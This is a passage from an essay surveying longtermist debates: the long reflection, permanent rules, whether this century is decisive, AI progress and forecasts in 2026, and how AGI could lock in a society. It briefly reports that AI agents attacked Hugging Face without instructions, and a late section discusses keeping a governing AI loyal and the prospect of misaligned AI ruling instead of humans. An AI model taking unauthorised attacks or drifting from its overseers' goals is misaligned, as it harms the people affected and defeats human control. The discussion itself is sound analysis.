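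Reflection might also be much faster with AI, and MacAskill now thinks it may not need to last very long. Stefan Torges partly disagrees in "How long is the long reflection?", a November 2026 article in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter. He separates learning facts, which AI can speed up enormously, from changing what one values. An AI might simulate a woman's future and tell her that after enough thought she would want to fill the universe with a certain crystal. If she doesn't want that now, the news gives her no reason to. Torges thinks she could come to want it only through her own experience and practice, which take about as long as a human life.

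If he is right, a society that wants its members to do their own reflecting should plan for decades or generations. That is much longer than the months some people now hope for, but far shorter than 10,000 years.

If he is right that people change their values partly by living differently, a society that allowed only discussion would reflect badly, because members who wanted an unusual way of life could argue for it but never show anyone how it worked. Any ban on drastic action would therefore have to leave plenty of room for small, reversible experiments. Robert Nozick described a world like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which many communities each pursue their own ideal, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on the others. Charbel Raphael proposes combining such local experiments with a budget for urgent problems and a shared culture based on viatopia.

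Finally, Stocker doubts whether people would find an answer through the reflection at all. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some genuine goods exclude one another. Ancient Athens and Sparta, for example, each achieved things the other could not. If Berlin was right, people will never find a single best society through debate, but they could still work out which ways of life can coexist and agree on terms for living together.

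### Rules that keep a society open

Even Nozick's communities need someone to stop one of them from conquering the rest. More generally, a society that keeps its options open must prevent people from closing them, and that may require rules that nobody can repeal. Popper observed that a majority might vote for a tyrant, and a society that makes this impossible has already made at least one rule permanent.

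Rules meant to bind later generations have a mixed record. In 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have protected slaveholders' power over enslaved people by permanently stopping Congress from abolishing slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the Civil War began before enough had done so for it to take effect. West Germany's constitution of 1949, by contrast, limits what those in power may do. It forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy, because its drafters remembered how Hitler had used legal powers to destroy a republic.

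A society might drop a good rule or keep a bad one. A permanent rule makes sense when the first mistake could be impossible to undo and the second would do fairly little harm.

| Possible rule | If a society drops it | If the rule is a mistake | Suitable form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody may rule without others having a way to remove them | A tyrant could take over for good | The world sometimes loses a wise ruler | Permanent |
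| Nobody may punish peaceful criticism | Every other mistake becomes harder to notice | Some harmful speech goes unpunished | Permanent principle, adjustable details |
| Adults may leave their community | Some communities could trap their members | Some traditions die out | Permanent principle, adjustable details |
| Nobody may send self-copying machines to other stars | Nobody could call the machines back | Humanity never leaves home | Strict but temporary |
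| Nobody may greatly enhance their own mind | Society may change in ways it later regrets | People miss much better lives | Open to regular votes |

Few rules should be permanent. If each has a 10% chance of being a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, three rules have a 27% chance of including at least one mistake, and ten have a 65% chance. For less critical rules, regular votes are safer. If each generation voted once and dropped good rules 2% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time, 82% of the good rules would survive ten votes, but only 3% of the bad ones would.

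The rule about self-copying machines is the hardest, because a single breach could be irreversible but a permanent ban could also be a trap. Much depends on what it takes to lift the ban. Suppose the world has ten large blocs, and after a century of debate each has a 90% chance of wanting to lift it. If all ten must agree, the chance of lifting it is about 35%. If seven are enough, it is about 99%. Requiring unanimity protects the world against a reckless majority, but it also lets one bloc keep everyone at home, which is Hanson's fear. Requiring a large majority, but not unanimity, seems a better compromise.

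In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the country leading in AI could pause development for one month, then decide whether to extend the pause by another month, and later by several, rather than choose the length of a ban in advance. One month is much easier to agree to than decades, and people would make each decision with better information. The leading country might even be able to pause alone without losing its lead.

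The same method can serve a dictator, MacAskill warns. A world government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then for 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Because each term is twice as long as the last, ten terms would cover more than 10,000 years. Even if each term carried a 5% chance of failure, the government would have a 60% chance of completing all ten. Emergency powers should therefore lapse unless someone other than their holders renews them.

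Someone would still have to write the first rules. MacAskill imagines that once human-level AI exists and is safe, the leading country could invite representatives of every country to a constitutional convention. They would have a month to decide questions such as who owns the resources of space and what rights AIs have, and could adopt a temporary constitution for a year if they needed more time. This would be fairer than letting the leading country decide alone, but it would let dictators speak for people who never chose them. Future generations would have no delegates, although the rules would bind them most. Every delegate would also know that the host could use its AI to impose its own terms if the talks failed.

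It may be unrealistic to expect a global convention to have perfect standing. Sixty-five delegates drafted West Germany's constitution while foreign armies occupied the country, and the public never approved it in a referendum. Bavaria's parliament voted against it. The constitution has nevertheless won wide acceptance, and its last article allows the German people to replace it with one they freely adopt. A global convention could copy that feature. Its delegates could claim the authority to stop anyone, including themselves, from making an irreversible choice for everyone else, without claiming to know the right choice.

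## Whether this century is unusually decisive

A convention to prevent irreversible choices is urgent only if people are about to make such choices. If the important ones are 500 years away, it may be better to leave them to descendants who will know more. Most people who want to slow AI, or to build defences before it arrives, believe that the present is an unusually decisive time.

Derek Parfit believed this too. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the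 galaxy.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, found almost no argument in Parfit's work for the claim that we are. The exception was a remark in a 2015 talk that a single disaster, such as a large asteroid, could end a species confined to one planet. Parfit also spoke of the next few centuries together, so his claim could be true even if the decisive century is the twenty-third.

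### Growth that cannot last

In *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series of posts on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky makes a more detailed case for this century in particular. He sees a good chance that technology developed this century, most likely advanced AI, will end humanity's time as the main force in world events. Whatever replaces humanity in that role may then build very stable civilisations across the galaxy, although he counts this stability among the weak points of his case.

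Karnofsky's argument begins with economic growth. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. In *This Can't Go On*, he calculates that after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. If growth can't continue at this rate for more than about 82 centuries, the present century is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be.

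Some readers objected that people can become richer without using more matter, by finding experiences they value more. Karnofsky replied with a deliberately absurd example. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as the whole world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the world economy would reach that level of value in about 9,150 years.

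He expects growth to end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion. For much of history, more people meant more ideas, which raised output and allowed the population to grow. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do research would restore it, because companies can copy software much faster than the number of human scientists can grow. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach the same physical limits in about 250 years, or in about 20 years if it doubled every month.

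David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to past economic growth, and the curve reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean the fastest growth that physical limits allow. The evidence is thin because the same history also fits a series of separate eras, each with its own growth rate. Karnofsky acknowledges this dispute. The growth figures show that people live in an unusual few thousand years, but Karnofsky needs his forecasts about AI to single out this century.

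### Most decisive ever, or decisive enough

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that there was a really good chance this was the most important century, or at least one "very high up there on the list". He was unsure whether a chance of only 0.1% would justify the same effort.

The weaker claim, that this century carries a substantial risk of permanent catastrophe, is enough for most decisions about technology. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 20% in the next. The next century is more dangerous, but people have to get through this one first, and a 10% chance of losing the whole future is a good reason to be careful now.

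MacAskill thinks the ranking still matters, because he is asking whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the investors' share of the world's wealth grows sevenfold over that time. A foundation might therefore do more good by waiting for a more decisive century. A government that has to decide whether a company may train a dangerous AI system can't wait that long, because the company will train the system or drop the plan well before then.

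### MacAskill's argument from priors

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as how much good someone could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly then, rather than investing it. What people could do counts, even if they don't do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, had great influence even if they kept quiet. Knowledge also counts, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of later history but had no way of knowing it had very little influence.

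He then tests the claim that people alive today are among the million or so most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that eventually spreads to the stars. He argues that before looking at any evidence, you should reason as if you were a random person from that civilisation's whole population, past, present and future. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars. If people settled 0.1% of them as densely as Earth, there would be a trillion trillion people to come, and your chance of being in the top million would be one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

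Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability, but MacAskill doubts anyone has evidence that strong. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the starting probability is one in 100 million. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence that favoured the claim by about ten million to one. The arguments for a hinge of history are informal, and even a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance favours its conclusion by only about three to one.

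MacAskill therefore thinks it more likely that people who believe they live at the hinge of history are mistaken. Events in one's own time are easier to notice than those of distant centuries, and people who want action to prevent extinction have a motive to exaggerate. He cites the Chinese official Li Si, who urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si exaggerated, and the dynasty collapsed about 15 years after its victory. But the moment still mattered, because the conquest created China's first empire, and later dynasties built on it for two thousand years.

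Very strong evidence is also more common than the comparison with medical trials suggests. People know, for example, that they were born early. Suppose that a trillion trillion people will live and that the million most influential are all among the first 200 billion. Someone who learns that she is in this early group should raise her estimate of the chance that she is one of the million from one in a million trillion to one in 200,000, which is five trillion times as high.

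MacAskill accepts part of this. He thinks that living before humanity has spread beyond one planet should greatly raise the estimate, and he calls fast economic and technological progress the strongest argument for the hinge. When inventions arrive quickly, people are more likely to reach a critical one. But humanity may stay on one planet for thousands of years, and growth could remain high for several centuries, so neither condition gives much reason to choose the twenty-first century over the twenty-second or twenty-third.

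### Mogensen's correction

Mogensen (2022) argues in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill tested the wrong claim. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will spread to the stars, so anyone who knew it was true would also know that extinction was not about to happen. Reducing the risk of extinction would then not be urgent. Parfit believed almost the opposite. He considered the present a hinge because humanity might not survive it.

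Andreas Mogensen therefore assumes that the *expected* future population is enormous, rather than the actual one. The expected population is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. If *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions, the chance of being among the top million is 1/*N*. When *N* is unknown, the chance is the same weighted average of 1/*N*, written E(1/*N*). Averaging the populations first and then dividing gives 1/E(*N*), which is generally not the right answer.

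The difference is easiest to see with centuries instead of people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that it is the first of a million.

| Possible future | Probability | *N* (centuries) | 1/*N* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This century is the last | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| A long future | 90% | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| **Average** | | **about 900,000** | **about 0.1** |

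The mistaken method divides 1 by the average of *N*, the number of centuries that remain. The long future contributes most of that average, so the method gives one chance in 900,000 that this century is the most influential of those remaining. The correct method averages 1/*N*, which gives about 10% because most of that average comes from the short future.

Mogensen does the same with people. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the probability that we are among the million most influential people living now or in the future is at least one in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times higher than MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

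He is right about the mathematics, so the hinge hypothesis no longer looks absurd before we consider the evidence. But the correction gives the hypothesis little positive support. In the example, almost all of the 10% comes from the possibility that no other centuries follow. If an unstoppable asteroid caused the extinction, this century would rank first only because no others followed, although nobody alive in it could have made a difference. A century is decisive only if people face a danger they can do something about, and only evidence about particular dangers can show whether they face one.

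### Spending, investing and later generations

MacAskill's other argument is that people have become better able to do good as knowledge has grown, and that if this continues, people in later centuries should be able to do more good than people today. An educated European in 1600 thought that witches could summon storms and that mice arose from piles of straw. He could have done nothing about an asteroid or a supervolcano, and he probably thought slavery natural. MacAskill would rather this man had passed his money on to people today than tried to do good with it himself. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970, when scientists had not yet developed the idea of nuclear winter and population ethics was barely a field.

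Mogensen objects that this argument depends on an unclear distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he allows that people in 1600 may have had unusual influence through shaping lasting values, for instance in religious institutions. That suggests shaping values counts as spending. Mogensen can't find a principle that separates spending from investing. If investment meant any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, it would include everything people do to improve the long-run trajectory, and altruists who cared most about that future would no longer have to choose between spending and investing.

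The trend also leaves out how much good investing does. Suppose a coin did one unit of good in 1600, ten in 1900 and 100 today, whether it was spent on good works or invested. Spending would have become a hundred times as effective, but altruists today would still have no reason to prefer investing. To show that they should wait, MacAskill would have to show that investing now does more good than spending.

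The argument from rising influence works well if later generations can act on their better knowledge, but it fails if a trap takes away their choices first. People in 2200 may understand ethics and technology far better than anyone alive now, but if a world dictatorship has ruled since 2090, they may be unable to use what they know.

### How much one safer century is worth

David Thorstad argued in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that greater danger this century often does not make it more important for the long-run future to reduce that danger. He extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, as he acknowledged in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

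In the simplest version, every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk, *r*, of human extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of all future centuries adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose people halve this century's risk from 20% to 10% but leave later risks unchanged. The value of the future rises from 4*v* to 4.5*v*, a gain of half a century's value. If the risk is 2% per century, halving this century's risk adds the same amount, from 49*v* to 49.5*v*. Even removing this century's risk adds only one century's value, because those who survive face the same danger again in the next century.

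Permanent tyranny gives a similar result. If each century of tyranny is as bad as a free century is good, avoiding it this century gains twice as much, but civilisation will still probably fall into it soon afterwards. Reducing this century's risk is worth more if life keeps improving. If the value of each century rises in proportion to its distance from the present, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50*v* when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.5*v* when it is 20%.

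These gains are small only compared with the enormous futures some philosophers imagine. Even a small cut in the risk would save, on average, millions of people alive today. Thorstad accepts that such work could be quite valuable, but he denies that pessimism about this century makes it astronomically valuable.

His conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, when the risk stays at 20% per century for a while and then falls.

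| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The case for treating this century as unusually decisive therefore depends on the dangerous period being short and the later risk being very low. New technology created most of the danger, and more powerful technology will follow, so anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why.

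### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience and prudence. Thorstad replies that neither explains how humanity would become wiser quickly, or how this would reduce risk enough. He gives the example of countries becoming more united. A country with 5% of the world's people bears only a twentieth of the harm from extinction, so if all countries acted as one, the danger would matter to them at most 20 times as much. He thinks the hypothesis needs a far larger change. But his figure limits how much more countries would care, and is little guide to what they would achieve. Agreement among governments might remove a danger that none of them could reduce alone.

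Growing wealth might also reduce risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model suggests that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety, and risk eventually falls. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he has doubts because AI and engineered viruses become dangerous through advances in technology rather than through consumption, and because countries may leave one another to pay for safety. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of his paper, suspected that the model's result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast.

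Parfit hoped people would settle other planets. That would protect humanity from asteroids, but natural risks make up only a tiny part of Ord's total. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably overcome a Martian colony with little difficulty, and an infected passenger could carry a virus there. Settlements light years apart would have more time to prepare, but building them would take millennia, and the table shows how little a distant improvement helps. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of space but agrees that dealing with one risk at a time won't be enough, and thinks humanity needs "a real game-changer".

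Many people expect AI to end the danger. A superintelligence might put the whole of civilisation under one authority that could prevent every other catastrophe. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission because AI is the most plausible way for the danger to end within a century or two. But a single permanent authority, which Buterin fears, could also be the worst trap of all.

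The possibility that the danger will pass matters even if it is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the best case in the table and a 90% chance to a risk that stays at 20% forever. The expected gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk is then about 16 centuries, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Like Mogensen's example, this shows how misleading it can be to calculate with one typical future. Expected-value calculations become hard to trust when the probability is one in a billion, because people could then claim enormous value for almost any project, but 10% is not a tiny probability.

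### What AI has done so far

The case that this century is unusually decisive depends largely on AI. In a series on Cold Takes, Karnofsky put the chance of AI advanced enough to transform science and the economy at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

Since then AI has advanced quickly on tests. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. By May, METR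 considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a full working month in about 14 months. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, and a model that fails half the time is not much use without supervision.

The best-known case for slower change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, and then people have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took about 40 years to gain the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect regulation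 and the need for reliability to slow the use of AI wherever mistakes are dangerous.

Economic evidence from 2026 partly supports them. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to an MIT Sloan article published in September.

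One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions has fared less well. They doubted that AI would do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating costs the giver money, though that is not quite the same as acting against one's interests.

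Their argument about adoption is also weakest for the uses that matter most to Karnofsky's case. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. Outside tests have been less impressive. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents did all the engineering on questions from two unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The attack on Hugging Face showed that some dangers don't depend on adoption either.

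### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ by decades. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports that the experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, which implies a chance of roughly 40% by then. Superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, gave 2047.

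Some of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition of AGI, which requires it to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Clark also works for a company that benefits if people expect rapid progress. But the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050 makes little difference to the claim that this century is unusually decisive, because both dates fall within it, though it matters enormously to a government deciding how much time it has to prepare. Forecasters could all be wrong, but anyone who accepts even the slower forecasts should expect AGI before 2100.

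It is still uncertain whether advanced AI would make any outcome permanent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI could change the world as much as electricity did and still leave people decades to correct their mistakes. The century would then be important but not unusually decisive. If AI instead speeds up its own development, people may face several irreversible choices within a few years. The evidence from 2026 makes this a serious enough possibility to justify great caution, but it doesn't show that this century is the most decisive there will ever be.

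MacAskill's emphasis has moved in the same direction. In 2020 he concluded that altruists should generally invest for the future. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compared society to molten glass, which people can still shape but may later set hard. In 2025, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people should start preparing for the decisions this would require. His 2026 proposals for viatopia and a global convention continue that work.

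None of this requires him to believe that the present is the most influential time ever, and in 2020 he had already named rapid technological progress as the best argument for that view. But it changes the practical advice, because altruists who expect superintelligence within a decade can gain little by investing their money and waiting for a more influential century. At 5% a year, money grows 17,000-fold over 200 years but by only 63% over ten.

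## Whether a state of society can become permanent

Choices made this century can decide the far future only if their effects last. Empires whose rulers expected them to last forever have disappeared, which is a reason for doubt. But some accidents of history have lasted far longer than anyone intended. For example, the width of most railway tracks comes from horse-drawn coal carts in the north of England.

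### How an early lead becomes a lock-in

Economists call an outcome **path dependent** if it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. The best-known model is by Brian Arthur. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he imagined two technologies, A and B, that each become more useful as more people adopt them. Half the buyers naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Douglas Puffert's *Path dependence* gives a version with numbers:

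1. When nobody has adopted either technology, a buyer who prefers A gets a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B. For a buyer who prefers B, the numbers are the other way round.
2. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to the benefit it gives the next buyer.
3. At first all buyers choose their own favourite, so the lead wanders up and down like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin.
4. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its popularity adds more than 2 to its benefit. Even buyers who prefer B now choose A, so the lead can only grow.

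Either technology can win. If A gets ten adoptions ahead by luck, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 75%. On average the contest is over after a little more than 400 buyers, and the result then becomes steadily harder to reverse. When A leads by 100 adoptions, a government that wanted to revive B would have to pay even the buyers who naturally prefer B more than 8 each to choose it.

The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A gives its first buyer a benefit of 10, and the benefit to later buyers rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. B's benefit starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten adoptions. Each buyer in turn chooses A, although the first hundred buyers would have gained about 26% more in total if they had all chosen B.

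Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that markets rarely make mistakes that someone could profitably correct. In the last example, a company that owned B could win over the first 20 buyers with discounts totaling 63. The next 80 buyers would then gain up to 948 more from B than from A, and the company could charge them for much of that gain. A bad technology should therefore win only if nobody sees the problem in time, or if correcting it would cost more than it is worth.

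The critics made a good case against the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard were dubious, and cited studies that found it had an advantage of only 2 to 6%. Railway gauge is a better example for Arthur's side. George Stephenson gave his early railways the same gauge as the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's routes still use it, although most engineers have preferred broader tracks. Puffert replies to the critics that people in such cases usually couldn't have known which choice would turn out best.

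Even a firm lock-in of this kind can end if somebody has the authority to change everything at once. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur imagined an island where drivers gradually settle on one side of the road, after which small incentives are not enough to make them switch. Sweden was locked into driving on the left in this way until 3 September 1967, when its government moved all traffic to the right in one morning.

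Sweden's government could do this because it had power over every driver. If a world government becomes locked in, no higher authority can correct it, and its rulers may not want to. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their conclusion to private markets and noted that less is known about other settings. Their objection is therefore a good reason to doubt stories about inferior keyboards, but it has little bearing on whether a tyranny could become permanent.

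### How states have ended

No state of society has yet proved permanent, but *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) discusses four causes of this instability and argues that AGI could weaken all of them.

| Cause of instability | Example | How AGI could weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
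| Ageing and death | Stalin's successors abandoned many of his policies | AI systems don't age, and AI might help doctors to stop ageing in people |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Inventors may eventually run out of major discoveries, or a dominant power could control their use |
| Revolt | The Shah of Iran fell in 1979 after his army stopped defending him | Loyal machines could replace soldiers and officials |

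Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Under a world government, people would have no other countries to compare with their own.

The last row of the table describes the most important change. Every ruler so far has depended on people who could refuse to obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of machines built to obey might have attacked it.

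Ending the other causes one at a time would prolong a regime less than one might expect. If each of the four has a 0.25% chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime lasts about 100 years on average, and removing three of them extends that only to 400. Evidence about dictators supports this. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most lose power in some other way first.

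States seem to become more fragile with age, up to a point. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues used survival analysis, which researchers also use to study human deaths, to estimate how likely a state of a given age is to end soon. If age made no difference, a state in its hundredth year would be as likely to end as one in its first. An earlier study of 42 empires found that age made no difference, according to the website Resilience.

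Scheffer and colleagues studied a larger sample, 324 premodern states from five millennia, and found a different pattern. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that enrich an elite might explain the rise. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) contrasts this with human ageing, in which the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much past 100. Because the risk for states levels off, a few can survive for millennia.

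This doesn't show that old states become safe. The risk may level off because the fragile states fell first and left the sturdier ones, even if each survivor is still getting weaker. Permanence would also require a much lower risk. If an old state had a 0.5% chance of ending each year, that risk would have to fall about 7,000-fold to give the state an even chance of lasting a million years. Nothing in the premodern record suggests that a government could reduce its risk that much with human officials and soldiers.

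But a way of life can outlast any one state. Chinese dynasties rarely lasted more than about 300 years, yet emperors ruled China, with interruptions, from 221 BC to 1912. A peasant who saw a dynasty fall would usually soon have lived under another emperor. Measuring how long states last therefore underestimates how long a bad system can survive.

### Storing values without errors

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI would make unprecedented stability possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any individual human, so their argument doesn't require superintelligence. An institution that wanted to pursue the same goals for millions of years would have to preserve those goals exactly, act on them faithfully, and prevent anyone from stopping it.

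Writing preserves goals badly because it leaves out so much. People still read the Bible, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about editing the genes of embryos. An AI could spend years discussing such cases with the founders of a government and then answer questions on their behalf long after they died. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

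The AI is a very long string of digits, which people can protect from accidental damage by keeping several copies and following the majority. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. With three copies, the chance that at least two fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If someone compares the copies every year and repairs any that have failed, adding more copies can keep the AI's goals safe for an extraordinarily long time.

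| Number of copies | Chance that most fail in one year | Chance that this happens within a million years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | practically certain |
| 3 | 0.03% | practically certain |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | about 1% |
| 21 | 1 in 30 million billion | 1 in 30 billion |

A failure in any one year is roughly nine trillion times less likely with 21 copies than with three. Engineers also have methods that need much less extra storage.

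These figures depend on the copies failing independently. If a meteorite destroys a building, it destroys every copy inside, so the institution would have to keep copies far apart. Distance doesn't help if the copies all run the same faulty software or receive the same harmful update. If an event that ruins every copy at once has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within a million years is about 63%, no matter how many copies the institution keeps.

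Error correction protects goals very well against random faults, but not against a clever attacker. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that copies would not fail independently in a large disaster, but they think only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could strike every copy at once. Their main uncertainty about attacks is cybersecurity, since a highly centralised world might be open to a hack that a more divided one would survive.

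Copying the goals accurately does not show whether the original goals were right. If the founders made a moral mistake or described their wishes badly, every copy would preserve the error.

### Keeping a learning system loyal

Perfect storage is not enough to make a society permanent, because an AI that governs the world has to learn. It will meet situations its founders did not foresee, and what it learns might change its goals. This would be easy to avoid if engineers could keep the AI's goals entirely separate from the rest of its thinking. But human values are spread across many habits, feelings and ways of thinking, and AI values may be similar.

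Changes in meaning are particularly hard to handle. Suppose a constitution requires the AI to preserve democracy, and engineers later learn to copy people's minds. If every copy gets a vote, a rich man can win elections by making millions of copies of himself. If copies get no vote, the law excludes beings who remember being citizens. Whichever rule the AI chose, some of its founders might have said it had abandoned their values.

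Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several ways to prevent gradual drift:

- The institution could often reset its AIs to an earlier, well-tested state.
- For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, explain the situation to each in a different way, and let them debate it.
- AIs that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot.
- Engineers could inspect an AI's internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

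These are sensible precautions, and no government has been able to reset its ministers. But voting among copies has the same weakness as storing them. A vote of nine will almost never go wrong if new experiences change each copy's goals at random 1% of the time, but an argument that persuades one copy to change its goals may persuade all nine. The different explanations would help only if the argument's effect depended on how the copies heard it.

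An institution could respond by refusing to hear dangerous arguments. It could ban some areas of philosophy, stop inventing new technology or keep society from changing at all. The authors are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years if it accepted complete stagnation. Stagnation would remove much of the need to learn, but it would also make the institution worse at handling surprises. The civilisation would also eventually have to leave Earth to survive the Sun's expansion.

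Before any of this, engineers would have to build an AI that reliably shared its founders' goals. They can't yet do this. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions. Finnveden and his co-authors think a government seeking lock-in would have an easier problem than today's companies. It would need only human-level AI, and it could use slow and expensive safety methods if it had already stopped everyone else from building faster systems.

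That is a plausible reason to think the problem can be solved in time, but it assumes that the government has gained control of AI development before losing control of its own AI. If the government fails, the authors expect misaligned AI to rule instead of humans. They leave open whether that AI could keep its own goals stable.

### Why a single dominant power matters

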